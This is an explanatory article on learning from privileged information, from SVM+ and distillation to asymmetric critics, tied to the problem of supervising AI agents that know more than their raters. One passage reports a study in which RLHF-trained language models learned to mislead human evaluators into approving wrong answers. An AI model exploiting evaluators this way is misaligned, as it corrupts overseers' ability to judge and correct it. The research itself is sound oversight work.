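# Learning from privileged information, and what it shows about supervising AI with weak signals

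## What is privileged information, and who has it when AI is supervised?

In machine learning, privileged information is information that developers have when they train a system but that the system will not have in use. The idea comes from Vladimir Vapnik, one of the founders of statistical learning theory, and the standard example is medical. In *Learning Using Privileged Information*, Vapnik and Izmailov (2015) look for a rule that uses what doctors know before an operation to predict its outcome three weeks afterwards. The records of earlier patients also show which procedures the surgeons carried out, what complications arose, and which symptoms developed in the first week or two. A training method can use this extra information, but the finished rule cannot take it as an input, because a new patient has no such record yet.

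Ordinary supervised learning starts from pairs $(x, y)$, where $x$ describes an example (the patient before surgery) and $y$ is its label, the answer the system should learn to give (the outcome). Learning with privileged information starts from triplets $(x, x^*, y)$, where $x^*$ is the extra material. Both aim to find the function of $x$ alone that is least likely to misclassify a new example.

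The extra material can come from the future, as in the surgery records or in currency forecasting, where the historical data also contain the later exchange rates. It can also be someone's interpretation of data the system already has. Vapnik and Izmailov describe a classifier for biopsy images whose training set includes a pathologist's written report interpreting each image.

Their motive was the common belief that human students need far fewer examples than machines do, which they attributed partly to teachers' explanations. Vapnik had already used that idea to develop an algorithm, SVM+, and bounds on how fast a learner can improve. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a critical review of one recent training method for language models, traces the idea from Vapnik's 2009 theory to work on teacher and student models, then to robotics and language models.

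Robotics researchers readily adopted learning from privileged information because robots often learn in simulators, which expose nearly everything. Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, lists information that a simulator can provide but a physical robot often cannot measure directly, including exact link velocities, contact forces, the pose of an object and the shape of the terrain.

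### Hidden states, histories and a game with two doors

A surgical prediction is a single answer, but a robot or a software agent acts many times, and what it does now affects what it can find out later. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) contains much of the vocabulary for this. Its running example is a robot finding its way around a large office building.

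The robot's true location is part of the hidden state, the facts about the environment that determine what happens next. The robot receives only an observation, which can be wrong because its sensors sometimes mistake a T-junction for an L-junction. Each action earns a reward, a number that scores it, and the return is the sum of the rewards over an episode. A policy is the robot's rule for choosing actions. A policy based only on the latest observation would choose the same action in every corridor that looks the same, so a good policy uses the history, meaning everything the robot has observed and done so far. Kaelbling and colleagues don't distinguish between actions that change the world and actions that gather information. Stopping to ask for directions takes time but reduces uncertainty, and the policy has to balance the two.

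A small game contains all of these parts. A prize is behind the left door or the right door, with equal probability. Opening the door with the prize earns 10, and opening the other door loses 10. Before choosing, the learner may give up 1 to look, which reveals the prize's location with certainty. The location is the hidden state, and the learner's history contains no information about it until the learner looks.

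- Guessing returns $\tfrac{1}{2}(10) + \tfrac{1}{2}(-10) = 0$ on average.
- Looking first and then opening the correct door returns $10 - 1 = 9$, which is the best the learner can do.

The game is a simplified version of the tiger problem that Kaelbling and colleagues use. In their version, one door hides a reward of 10 and the other hides a tiger, with a penalty of 100 for opening that door. The agent can listen for a penalty of 1, but it hears the tiger on the correct side only 85% of the time. Over a long run of rounds, its best policy is to keep listening until it has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other. Li, Xie and Lu (2025), in *Guided Policy Optimization under Partial Observability*, made listening fully reliable and added a teacher who knows from the start where the tiger is.

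### Who holds the extra information

Vapnik's teacher supplied explanations alongside the labels. In later work the teacher is usually a model or policy whose outputs the student learns to match, a process usually called distillation. At each step the teacher assigns probabilities to the possible actions, and training pushes the student's probabilities towards them. The teacher may compute its probabilities from the full hidden state, while the student has to compute its own from observations or its history. In Lee's robotics setting, the teacher trains in the simulator with privileged inputs, and the student learns to reproduce the useful part of the teacher's behaviour from sensors the real robot carries. Only the student is tested at the end.

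With language models, the teacher and student can be the same model. Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*, wanted to train a smaller model on the successes of a stronger one. The makers of leading models often hide the full reasoning and show only the actions, so there is no complete record to imitate. The researchers therefore put information about the stronger model's successful actions into the smaller model's prompt. This information was either the full list of tool calls with their arguments, only the names of the tools, or a hint that the smaller model wrote for itself after reading the successful attempt. The smaller model acts as the teacher when its prompt includes this information and as the student otherwise.

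The extra information can also go to a critic. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from the rewards its own attempts earn, developers often train a critic alongside the actor, the policy that chooses actions. The critic estimates the expected return $R$ given the history $h$, written $V(h) = \mathbb{E}[R \mid h]$. Training then compares the actual return with this estimate, making actions more probable when the return is higher and less probable when it is lower. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) points out that the critic's inputs can differ from the policy's because the critic isn't needed after training.

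Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026) tried this with Sudoku in *Le Critique*. Their actor, a language model, fills in one missing cell per turn and sees only the puzzle and its own work so far, while the critic also sees the completed grid. The solution makes it far easier for the critic to tell whether a half-filled grid can still be completed correctly, which is otherwise hard to do without solving much of the puzzle. The actor never receives the solution or any moves to copy, only a correction to how much credit each of its own moves deserves.

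When AI agents are supervised, the learner often has privileged information that the supervisor lacks. A supervisor here is the person or model whose labels, ratings or rewards define what the learner is trained to do. An agent that has spent an hour reading files and running commands may have a lot of information about its task that its supervisor does not. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, starts from the case of a robot or software agent that has inspected a situation its human supervisor cannot directly assess. In Tong's model, the AI has private information about how good its proposed action is, and the human has private information about what she wants. Tong studies whether the human should step in while the agent is running. The same asymmetry arises during training whenever the human's ratings serve as the reward. Her feedback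 is then a weak signal, because it is based on less information than the learner could in principle have.

| Arrangement | Better-informed party | What the learner gets from the other party | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher and student | Teacher | Outputs to match | A language model with a stronger model's tool calls in its prompt teaches the same model without them (Penaloza and colleagues) |
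| Critic and actor | Critic | Estimates that adjust the credit for its own actions | The critic has the solved Sudoku grid and the actor does not (Venkatraman and colleagues) |
| Supervisor and learner | Learner | Labels, ratings or rewards | An agent has inspected a situation that its human supervisor cannot assess (Tong) |

Strictly speaking, the bottom row of the table involves no privileged information, because the agent keeps its extra facts after training. The human rater, who sets the goal, is the one who lacks them. This gap is more serious because the rater's verdict is an opinion, and training treats it as the goal. In the earlier examples, the Sudoku actor's reward does not depend on the critic's opinion, and the surgical outcomes in the hospital's files are what happened to the patients.

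An experiment in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) shows how much human approval of a model's answers can differ from their correctness. RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, rewards a model based on people's judgements of its outputs. The researchers replaced their usual, imperfect reward with a perfect one, given only for correct answers or for programs that passed every unit test. Correctness increased, but human evaluators' approval rose only slightly and in some cases fell, partly because the model had no incentive to explain its correct answers convincingly. With the imperfect reward, approval rose much more, but evaluators also accepted wrong answers more often. The researchers interpret this as evidence that the model had learned to exploit the evaluators' weaknesses.

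### Not seeing and not understanding

A supervisor can know less than the learner because she doesn't see some of the facts, or because she sees them but cannot work out what they imply. The research agenda of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, covers both cases. AISI's *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning* suggests modelling flawed human judgement either as partial observability or as a "time-complexity gap", which roughly means that the model can do more computation on a problem than the human rater.

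ChatGPT's web browsing is a simple case of an AI seeing information that its supervisor doesn't. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) point out in *When Your AIs Deceive You* that the model reads pages online and writes an answer, which the user rates thumbs up or thumbs down without seeing the pages. OpenAI's privacy policy allowed the company to train on that feedback. The user may be unable to tell a faithful summary of a page from an invented one. In the paper's mathematical version, the AI's policy has access to the full state, while the human has only a sequence of observations and a belief about the states that produced them.

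The user could open the pages. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) examines systems in which a person or a model delegates work to several agents, each with its own prompt, tools and line of reasoning. Watching everything they do is possible in principle but difficult in practice. A human has more to check as the task gets more complex, and a supervising language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. Supervisors therefore often miss information because they have decided, sensibly or not, that it isn't worth the effort of looking.

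In code review, a human supervisor can see everything an agent changed in a program and still not understand it. The reviewer gets a diff, which shows every line the agent added or removed. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that human reviewers are still badly placed to catch the agent's mistakes, because the code is plausible and internally consistent, and finding its subtle errors requires running the full test suite or exhaustively tracing how data moves through the program. Reviewers, the paper contends, end up approving the code because it looks right and real scrutiny takes too much effort. This is a position paper promoting a remedy, which is to have an independent agent review the code and call in a human only when it is unsure or the stakes are high.

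That remedy has its own difficulties. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) gave plausible but wrong patches to reviewers from Anthropic's Claude 5.5 family. The Haiku model, at its high effort setting, accepted 28 wrong patches, and in 16 of those reviews it had named the defect. Lack of access to the code did not cause those 16 errors. They may have been failures of understanding, or the reviewer may have decided that the task never required the behaviour in question, but the researchers did not check which.

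Giving the user the web pages would at least show her the evidence. The code reviewer already has the diff, but an expert explanation of what it means, similar to the pathologist's report, might help. Both gaps are part of what alignment researchers call the informed oversight problem, which is the task of getting a supervisor to know whatever the agent knows about the quality of its own actions.

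Research on privileged information has mostly given the extra information to the teacher or the critic, and its successes come from that setup. Which of those results still hold when the learner has it instead?

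## Why should extra information during training speed up learning, and does it?

Privileged information is available only during training, so it can help the finished system only indirectly. Vapnik and Izmailov's explanation of how it helps starts from the result in statistical learning theory that a learner needs far fewer examples when one of the rules it can choose from fits all of its training data.

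Suppose a system must choose one rule from a fixed set to sort biopsy images into cancer and non-cancer. The training data are separable if at least one rule in the set classifies every training image correctly. The set's flexibility also matters. The VC dimension $d$ measures this flexibility as the largest number of examples that the rules can label in every possible way. Straight lines in a plane have a VC dimension of 3, because they can divide three points that aren't in a row into two classes in every possible way, but can't do this for any four points.

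With $n$ training examples, the theory gives an upper bound on the probability that the chosen rule will misclassify a new one. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the bounds are:

- for separable data, about $d/n$
- for non-separable data, the rule's error rate on the training data plus about $\sqrt{d/n}$

Because of the square root, the non-separable case can require about 300 times as many examples. In Vapnik and Izmailov's illustration, 320 examples in the separable case give the same order of bound as 100,000 in the non-separable case, since the square root of 100,000 is about 316. These are worst-case guarantees, and a particular dataset may need far fewer examples.

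### The oracle teacher and SVM+

Vapnik and Izmailov look for the explanation in the support vector machine (SVM), a method that separates two classes with a flat boundary. The SVM gives each example a score $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$, which is positive on one side of the boundary and negative on the other. With labels $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, it tries to achieve $y f(x) \ge 1$ for every training example, which puts the example on the correct side with some room to spare. If the data aren't separable, the method allows each example a shortfall, called its slack and written $\xi$:

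$$y_i f(x_i) \ge 1 - \xi_i, \qquad \xi_i \ge 0.$$

An example with $y f(x) = 0.3$ has a slack of 0.7, so it is on the correct side of the boundary but too close to it. An example with $y f(x) = -0.5$ has a slack of 1.5 and is on the wrong side. Training keeps the total slack small.

With separable data, the SVM has to estimate only the position of the boundary. With non-separable data, it must also estimate a slack for each of the $n$ examples, so it always has more unknowns than examples. Vapnik and Izmailov guessed that this is why learning slows down. To test the guess, they imagined an oracle teacher who gives the student each training example's slack under the best rule in the set. The student then has only the boundary to estimate, and its error is at most the best rule's error plus a term of order $d/n$, which is the same fast rate as with separable data.

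Real teachers don't know the slacks. SVM+, the algorithm Vapnik developed for privileged information, estimates them from $x^*$ instead. It replaces the $n$ separate slacks with a single function, $\xi_i = w^* \cdot x_i^* + b^*$, and fits this function and the boundary together:

$$\min_{w,\,b,\,w^*,\,b^*} \; \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\|w\|^2 + \gamma \|w^*\|^2\right) + C \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left(w^* \cdot x_i^* + b^*\right)$$

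The constraints are the same as before, except that the function replaces each slack. The constants $C$ and $\gamma$ set how much each part counts. If $x^*$ consists of ten numbers, SVM+ has eleven unknowns to estimate for the slacks, however many examples there are. After training, developers discard $w^*$ and $b^*$ and keep only the boundary, which takes $x$ alone.

The fast rate may be lost in this substitution. The error bound for SVM+ has a term of order $(d + d^*)/n$, where $d^*$ is the VC dimension of the functions that estimate the slacks, so those functions have to be simple. A second term depends on how quickly the estimated slack function approaches the best one available. In standard situations that happens at the slow rate, $\sqrt{d^*/n}$. It happens faster only if the teacher has chosen the privileged information well, and Vapnik and Izmailov say they are guessing that a really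 intelligent teacher can do this. Their theory explains how privileged information could speed up learning, but gives no way to tell whether a particular kind, such as a pathologist's reports, will do so.

Sharmanska, Quadrianto and Lampert (2014), in *Learning to Transfer Privileged Information*, interpret the slacks as a record of which training examples are easy and which are hard. Their own method, Margin Transfer, first trains an SVM on the privileged information alone and measures how far each example lies on the correct side of its boundary. It then trains a second SVM on the ordinary inputs, requiring a wide margin only for the examples that had one in the first SVM. If an example can't be classified even with the privileged information, the ordinary input probably won't be enough either, and forcing the second SVM to fit it would lead to overfitting. This assumes that the same examples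 are hard in both forms. The assumption would fail for a badly blurred photograph with an accurate caption, since the first SVM could classify it easily from the caption but the second would have only the blurred image.

Vapnik and Izmailov proposed a second mechanism, in which the student learns to estimate the privileged features. They tested it on detecting ground targets in aerial video. In use, the system would have only a low-resolution camera that covers large areas quickly, but during training it also had close-up pictures from a high-resolution camera. Software extracted 15 features from the low-resolution pictures and 116 from the high-resolution ones. The student learned to predict each of the 116 from the 15, and the final classifier used the 15 measured features together with the 116 predictions.

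With 192 training examples, the largest number tested, the method closed almost 70% of the gap in error rate between a classifier using the 15 features and one using the real high-resolution features. The classifier with the real features still made only half as many errors. The method computes its predictions from the 15 features, so those predictions add no new facts about the scene, and the whole gain comes from making better use of a small training set.

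### Learning from a teacher's probabilities

SVM+ works only for one family of models. Lopez-Paz, Bottou and colleagues (2015), in *Unifying distillation and privileged information*, a group that included Vapnik, proposed a method that works with any classifier. They combined privileged information with distillation, which Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues had used to compress a large model into a smaller one. Their generalized distillation has two training stages:

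1. Train a teacher to predict the label $y$ from the privileged information $x^*$.
2. Train a student to predict from the ordinary input $x$, using both the true labels and the teacher's probabilities.

The teacher's probabilities for example $i$, called soft labels, are $s_i = \sigma(f_t(x_i^*)/T)$. Here $f_t$ is the teacher's raw score for each class, $\sigma$ is the softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities, and $T$ is a temperature that makes the probabilities more even when it is high. The student $f_s$ then minimizes

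$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[(1-\lambda)\,\ell\big(y_i, \sigma(f_s(x_i))\big) + \lambda\,\ell\big(s_i, \sigma(f_s(x_i))\big)\Big],$$

where $\ell$ measures how far the student's probabilities are from their target. The imitation parameter $\lambda$ sets the balance: at 0 the student ignores the teacher, and at 1 it ignores the true labels. A true label records only that a biopsy was cancerous. A soft label of 0.55 also shows that it was a close call.

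The argument for a faster rate rests on assumptions about all the parties. Lopez-Paz and colleagues assume that a student learning from labels alone would improve at the slow rate, $1/\sqrt{n}$, and that the teacher, with its better view of the problem, improves at the fast rate, $1/n$. They assume that the student learns to match the teacher at a rate of $1/n^{\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ between ½ and 1. Adding the teacher's error to the student's error in copying it gives a bound of order

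$$\frac{|F_s| + |F_t|}{n^{\alpha}} + \varepsilon_l + \varepsilon_t,$$

where $|F_s|$ and $|F_t|$ are the flexibility of the student's and the teacher's rules. The last two terms are errors that more data cannot remove: $\varepsilon_t$ is what the teacher would still get wrong, and $\varepsilon_l$ is what the student would still fail to reproduce. Having a teacher pays off if its rules are simple, both leftover errors are small and $\alpha$ is greater than ½. For the condition on $\alpha$ the paper offers a plausible reason, that soft labels contain more information per example, but no proof. And $\varepsilon_l$ can cancel the whole benefit, because it includes everything about the teacher's answers that the student cannot work out from $x$.

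The paper's simulations show how much this depends on the kind of extra information. Each task had 50 ordinary features and 200 training examples, and the researchers averaged accuracy over 100 repetitions.

| Privileged information | Student without it | Distilled student | Teacher, using it at test time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact distance from the true boundary, where the labels are noisy | 88% | 95% | 96% |
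| The three features that determine the label, the same three for every example | 89% | 97% | 98% |
| Noise-free versions of the ordinary features | 68% | 70% | 90% |
| The three features that determine the label, a different three for each example | 55% | 56% | 96% |

An example's distance from the boundary serves the same purpose as the oracle's slacks. Knowing which three of the 50 features matter makes the problem much smaller. In both tasks, the student's own features contain all the information the teacher uses, so the student can still apply what it learned when the teacher is unavailable after training.

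Noise-free features also give the teacher a large advantage, 22 percentage points over the untaught student, but most of it is out of the student's reach. The student has to work with noisy features after training, and no teacher can tell it in advance what the noise will be. The noise in this simulation was as strong as the signal, so even the best possible rule based on the noisy features would be right only 75% of the time (its score and the noise-free score have a correlation of $1/\sqrt{2}$, so they have the same sign with probability ¾). Much the same is true when the relevant features change from example to example, because the student never finds out which three count.

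### Does the advantage last?

Provodin, Katsimerou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Knowledge Transfer in Learning Using Privileged Information*, reran these experiments with increasing amounts of data. In the task with noisy labels, they confirmed the original advantage with 200 examples, where the distilled student's accuracy was 0.95 and that of a student without privileged information was 0.87. The second student's accuracy rose to 0.92 with 500 examples and 0.94 with 1,000, and the gap was gone with 2,000. Noise flips between 4% and 5% of the labels in this task, so 0.95 is close to the highest accuracy possible. In the task where the same three features always determine the label, the student without privileged information needed 5,000 examples to catch up.

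Two of the original paper's other successes turned out to have different causes. In one, the student classified handwritten digits from 7 by 7 pixel images, while its teacher had the full 28 by 28 images. The original experiment stopped after 50 passes through the training data. When Provodin and colleagues trained for longer, the student without a teacher caught up. They also point out that the distilled student's teacher had needed 50 passes of its own, so the method had not saved any computation.

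The other success involved predicting the forces in a robot arm's joints. The original code divided the teacher's labels by the temperature, so higher temperatures pushed them towards zero. Provodin and colleagues got the best student when they replaced the teacher's labels with zeros.

They found a similar problem with TRAM, a method that *Transfer and Marginalize* (2022) introduced for training on unreliable labels. Its neural network has a shared part, which processes $x$, and two output branches. One branch also receives $x^*$, and its errors train the shared part. The other branch receives only the shared part's output and makes the predictions when the system is in use. The idea is that $x^*$ can account for the bad labels, for example by identifying a careless annotator, so that the shared part learns from the good ones.

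Provodin and colleagues tested this on the original paper's synthetic task, in which 30% of the labels are random and $x^*$ identifies which ones. TRAM learned faster than an ordinary network, though the ordinary network caught up with enough training. But TRAM learned equally fast when they replaced $x^*$ with a vector of zeros, so the speed came from the network's design, not from the privileged information. This control covers only the synthetic task, whereas *Transfer and Marginalize* also tested TRAM on larger image and text datasets. Researchers have since run other forms of the control with language models.

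Provodin and colleagues tried both methods on four real datasets. Scores for Repeat Buyers and Heart Disease are on a scale where random guessing gets 0 and perfect ranking gets 100. Scores for the other two are percentages of correct answers.

| Dataset | Privileged information | No privileged information | Generalized distillation | TRAM | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat Buyers (will a shopper buy?) | Clicks and items added to the cart | 63.1 | 62.9 | 62.9 | 73.2 |
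| Heart Disease | Age, income and other demographic facts | 61.6 | 61.1 | 61.6 | 67.4 |
| NASA-NEO (is an asteroid hazardous?) | Some of the asteroid's properties | 90.3 | 90.3 | 90.3 | 91.4 |
| Smoker or Drinker | Some of the patient's medical data | 69.1 | 69.1 | 66.5 | 73.1 |

The teacher was better on every dataset, so the privileged information was clearly relevant. But none of the students gained from it, and TRAM did noticeably worse on the last dataset.

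There is a general reason to expect this when data are plentiful. Imagine a perfect teacher, which outputs the true probability of the label given both $x$ and $x^*$. The student sees only $x$, so the closest it can come to matching the teacher is the average of the teacher's answers over all the values of $x^*$ that might go with that $x$:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,p(y \mid x, x^*) \mid x\,\big] = p(y \mid x).$$

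A student with enough ordinary labels also learns the right-hand side, so even a perfect teacher leads it to the same result. The teacher can make the training signal less noisy, which helps with 200 examples but makes very little difference with the roughly 260,000 in the Heart Disease data.

A real teacher also makes its own errors. Provodin and colleagues analyzed a linear model in which the privileged features are independent of the ordinary ones. A perfect teacher would help in this model by removing the random noise in the labels. But a teacher estimated from the same data makes the student's estimates slightly less stable than they would be without a teacher, because the teacher has more coefficients to estimate.

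Provodin and colleagues conclude that there is no solid evidence that these methods work in realistic settings, though they don't claim to have shown that privileged information can never help. Their tests on real data were unfavourable to the methods. The datasets were large, while the theory predicts the most benefit for small ones, and in two of them the privileged information consisted of ordinary features that had been set aside.

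### When examples are scarce

The best evidence for a benefit comes from problems like Vapnik's surgery example, where the extra information records what happened between the prediction and the outcome. *Using Time-Series Privileged Information for Provably Efficient Learning of Prediction Models* (Karlsson, Willbo and colleagues, 2021) studies a simple method for such problems. The method learns to predict each set of measurements from the one before it, and the outcome from the last set, rather than learning to predict the outcome directly from the first. It then chains these predictions together, so in use it needs only the first measurements.

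A chain with one number at each stage shows where the gain comes from. Let $x_1$ be a measurement before surgery, $x_2$ a measurement a week later and $y$ the outcome, with

$$x_2 = a x_1 + \text{noise}, \qquad y = b x_2 + \text{noise}.$$

To predict $y$ from $x_1$, the learner needs the product $ab$. It can estimate the product directly from pairs of $x_1$ and $y$, but noise from both steps then affects the estimate. It can also make a chained estimate, by estimating $a$ from the first step and $b$ from the second and multiplying them. Suppose $a$ and $b$ are both 1, and $x_1$ and both noise terms have a variance of 1. With a reasonably large number of examples $n$, the expected squared error is about $2/n$ for the direct estimate and $1.5/n$ for the chained one, so the chained method needs only three quarters as many examples for the same accuracy. This reduction is useful, but it is much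 smaller than a reduction from 100,000 examples to 320, because both errors shrink in proportion to $1/n$.

Karlsson and colleagues prove that chaining is never worse, on average, than ordinary least-squares regression on the first measurements, which is the best unbiased method that ignores the intermediate data. The proof assumes that each stage depends only on the one before it, and that every step is linear with Gaussian noise of equal size in all directions. If either the steps or the outcome have no noise, the two methods coincide.

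Real data don't satisfy these conditions exactly, and the results were mixed. The researchers predicted air pollution in five Chinese cities six hours ahead, from 200 training examples, using the hourly readings in between as privileged information. With these readings, the share of variation explained rose from 0.58 to 0.62 in Shanghai and from 0.45 to 0.49 in Guangzhou, and stayed at 0.64 in Beijing. For forecasts 24 hours ahead, the chained method was consistently worse than direct prediction, probably because small errors in the learned steps added up over the longer chain.

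The medical results were more favourable, and chaining improved predictions for both Alzheimer's disease and multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. The Alzheimer's task was to predict patients' condition four years after a first visit, with the visits after one, two and three years as privileged information. The myeloma data covered only 1,143 patients.

The same paper shows that distilling the chained model into a linear student produces a weighted average of the chained model and the direct one. When the assumptions of the proof hold, the student's error lies between theirs, so using the chained model itself would be more accurate. When the assumptions fail, the average can beat both models, because the true labels partly correct the chained model's errors. This happened in the 12-hour pollution forecasts, where distillation gave the best results.

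The clicks in Repeat Buyers didn't help the student, even though online shopping has the same structure as these medical problems, with a click coming between seeing a product and buying it. The most likely reason is that the dataset has so many examples that little noise is left for the intermediate steps to remove.

### Can developers tell in advance?

Collecting privileged information costs money, and how complicated the information is can help developers judge beforehand whether it will be worth collecting. Sharoni and Sabato (2023), in *On the Capacity Limits of Privileged ERM*, analysed a general version of SVM+ that Pechyony and Vapnik proposed in 2010. In the form they studied, one function uses the privileged information to choose training examples to ignore, such as those labelled by an unreliable crowd worker, and another function classifies the rest from $x$. Training minimizes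 the number of examples that are either ignored or misclassified.

Pechyony and Vapnik derived their guarantees from the claim that when two sets of functions are combined, the VC dimension of the combination is the sum of the two sets' dimensions. Sharoni and Sabato found an error in the proof and constructed a counterexample in which each set has dimension $d$ and the combination has dimension $3d$ instead of $2d$. Under their corrected analysis, the guarantee for the privileged method can match or beat the one for ordinary learning only if $d^*$, the dimension on the privileged side, is at most about 2.25 times $d$.

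This counts against a common use of privileged information, training a classifier for low-quality images with the help of high-quality ones. The aerial-camera classifier did benefit from that approach, but it used a different method, and a limit on worst-case guarantees doesn't rule out success on a particular dataset. Sharoni and Sabato also suggest that complicated privileged information might help in practice by making the training computation easier, for instance by identifying outliers.

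A more direct answer came in September 2026. Bokov, Schmitt and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Value of Privileged Information Using a PAC-Bayesian Approach*, propose a number that developers can compute from the training data before they train a model. PAC-Bayesian theory starts from a prior, a probability distribution over possible rules chosen before seeing any data. For each rule $h$ with training error $r(h)$, the method computes $e^{-\lambda r(h)}$, which is close to 1 for rules that fit well and close to 0 for rules that fit badly. (The constant $\lambda$ sets how sharply it penalizes errors and has nothing to do with the imitation parameter in distillation.) The average over the prior is

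$$Z = \mathbb{E}_{h \sim \text{prior}}\left[e^{-\lambda r(h)}\right],$$

and it is large if many plausible rules fit the data. Computing the same average for rules that also use $x^*$ gives $Z^*$. The proposed measure is the difference $\Delta Z = \log Z^* - \log Z$. If it is positive, the error bound for a predictor that always has the privileged information is tighter than the bound for one that never has it.

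Bokov and colleagues call this the potential of the privileged information and distinguish it from its realization. A usable system has to turn rules that need $x^*$ into rules that don't, which can raise the training error by some amount $D$. If $\Delta Z$ is greater than $\lambda D$, the system trained with privileged information also has a tighter bound than the one trained without it. Even when the potential is high, the conversion can therefore erase all of it.

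They tested the measure on two small problems. In one, a model had to learn the shape of two overlapping clusters from eight points, with each point's cluster as privileged information. Across different degrees of overlap, $\Delta Z$ and the actual improvement on test data had a correlation of 0.911. The other was a classification task with 50 examples and corrupted labels near the boundary. Its privileged information was a rough measure of each example's distance from the boundary. As the researchers made that measure less reliable, both $\Delta Z$ and the gain in accuracy shrank.

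These results are encouraging, but both experiments had favourable conditions. The bounds apply only to error measures with a fixed maximum, and neither experiment used one, so $\Delta Z$ was an indicator rather than a guarantee. $\Delta Z$ may also be difficult to compute for large models. More importantly, the model in both experiments kept the same parameters once $x^*$ was gone, so there was no conversion loss to account for. The experiments therefore don't cover a case like Repeat Buyers, where the teacher had a large advantage and none of it reached the student.

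### Why a better teacher need not mean a better student

A teacher can be better because it has more facts or because its facts make the problem easier to learn. You can't tell which from its score alone, and only the second advantage can carry over fully to the student.

Ding and Akoglu (2026) built their method around this in *Toward Privileged Foundation Models*. They work on models that learn from many synthetic tables of data and can then make predictions about a new table without further training. Because developers generate the synthetic tables, they know exactly which process produced each one, including means and variances that can only be estimated from the table. Ding and Akoglu give the model a description of this process during training and also train it to reconstruct the description from the table. During training, they gradually replace the true description with the reconstructed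 one, which is the only one the model will have when it is used.

In a test on detecting outliers, the model with the reconstructed description learned faster and reached a lower error than one trained without privileged information. It performed about as well as a model that received the true means and variances even at test time. The extra information helped because the table already contained most of it, but in a form that made it hard to extract.

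The most promising privileged information either indicates how much weight a training example deserves, as its distance from the decision boundary does, or provides something the student can learn to estimate from its own input, such as a high-resolution feature or an intermediate stage of a disease. Even then, it helps most when there are few examples. A fact the student can neither observe nor infer will improve the teacher but do little for the student, and it can even harm a student that copies an expert's actions.

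*PAST* (2026), a paper on training language models, proves that a perfect teacher can be useless. In the proof, a student has to produce a string of zeros and ones in which all the digits are the same. At first it picks every digit at random, so with ten digits it has a 1 in 512 chance of succeeding. The teacher knows the last digit of each attempt the student has made and recommends that digit at every position. When the teacher writes a string itself, it follows its own recommendation, so it always succeeds.

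The student learns from the teacher's recommendations on its own attempts. At each position it sees only the digits it has already written, and because it chose them at random, they contain no information about the last digit. Across many attempts, the teacher recommends zero and one equally often, which is how the student was already choosing. Training therefore changes nothing, and the student still fails 511 times out of 512. It could succeed every time by repeating its first digit, but it can't learn that rule from the teacher's advice on these attempts.

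## How can a critic that sees the hidden state train a policy that does not?

The student in the last example learned nothing because its teacher's recommendations depended on a digit the student couldn't see. A critic with privileged information only helps judge the actions the actor chose, rather than recommending actions itself. Researchers call this an asymmetric actor-critic because the two models receive different inputs.

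### From rewards to updates

The actor is a policy $\pi_\theta(a \mid h)$, which gives the probability of each action $a$ after a history $h$. Training adjusts its parameters $\theta$ to increase $J$, the expected return. The probability of a whole episode is a product of the actor's choices and the environment's responses. Only the choices depend on $\theta$, so the environment's part drops out of the gradient:

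$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t G_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)\Big]$$

Here $G_t$ is the reward the actor collects from step $t$ onwards, and $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ is the change in the parameters that makes the chosen action more probable. Training reinforces an action more strongly when more reward follows it.

This rule is right on average but noisy, because much of the reward may have nothing to do with the action. Subtracting a baseline $b$ from $G_t$ can remove some of the noise. The average update stays the same as long as $b$ doesn't depend on the chosen action, because the probabilities of all the actions always sum to 1:

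$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid h)\, b\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid h) = b\, \nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid h) = b\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

The usual baseline is the critic's estimate $V(h_t)$, and the difference $G_t - V(h_t)$ is the action's advantage.

In the Sudoku task, suppose 50% of the actor's half-filled grids already contain a mistake and can no longer earn the reward of 1, and the actor correctly completes 90% of the others. A critic that can't tell the two kinds of grid apart predicts 0.45 for all of them. Every later move on a spoiled grid gets an advantage of −0.45, although none of those moves caused the failure. A critic with the solution predicts 0 for spoiled grids and 0.9 for sound ones, so later moves on a spoiled grid get an advantage of 0. The average squared advantage falls from about 0.25 to 0.045.

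Extra information never makes the best possible prediction worse on average. Venkatraman and colleagues note that this isn't guaranteed for a real critic, which may fail to learn how to use the information. Better predictions also don't always make updates less noisy, because an update's size depends on how improbable the chosen action was as well as on its advantage.

The critic can use any hidden fact that is independent of the actor's current choice, given the history. This includes the completed grid but not the outcome of the current attempt. A critic with access to the outcome could predict every return exactly, so every advantage would be zero and the actor would learn nothing.

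The critic affects only the size and direction of the updates, which is why developers can delete it after training.

### The first robots

*Asymmetric Actor Critic for Image-Based Robot Learning* (Pinto, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method for robots that handle objects using camera images. The researchers trained in a simulator, giving the critic the exact state and the actor only rendered images. The critic could therefore learn which situations were promising without first learning to interpret images. Policies trained this way did significantly better on a range of simulated tasks. They then ran policies on a real robot, which picked up, pushed and moved a block without any real-world training.

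Asymmetric critics have since contributed to drone racing and to controlling the plasma in a fusion reactor, as Lambrechts, Ernst and Mahajan (2025) note in *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms*. The gains can be large. *Privileged Critic Training Enables Sensor-Free Thruster Fault Adaptation in End-to-End RL* (2026) tested controllers for a vehicle whose thrusters can fail. A policy with no memory and no information about the faults succeeded in 4.8% of trials. The same policy succeeded in 66.4% when it was trained with a critic that had information about the faults. Adding memory to the actor raised this only to about 70%. Since the memoryless actor had no information about which thrusters had failed, it had presumably learned a way of steering that works under many faults.

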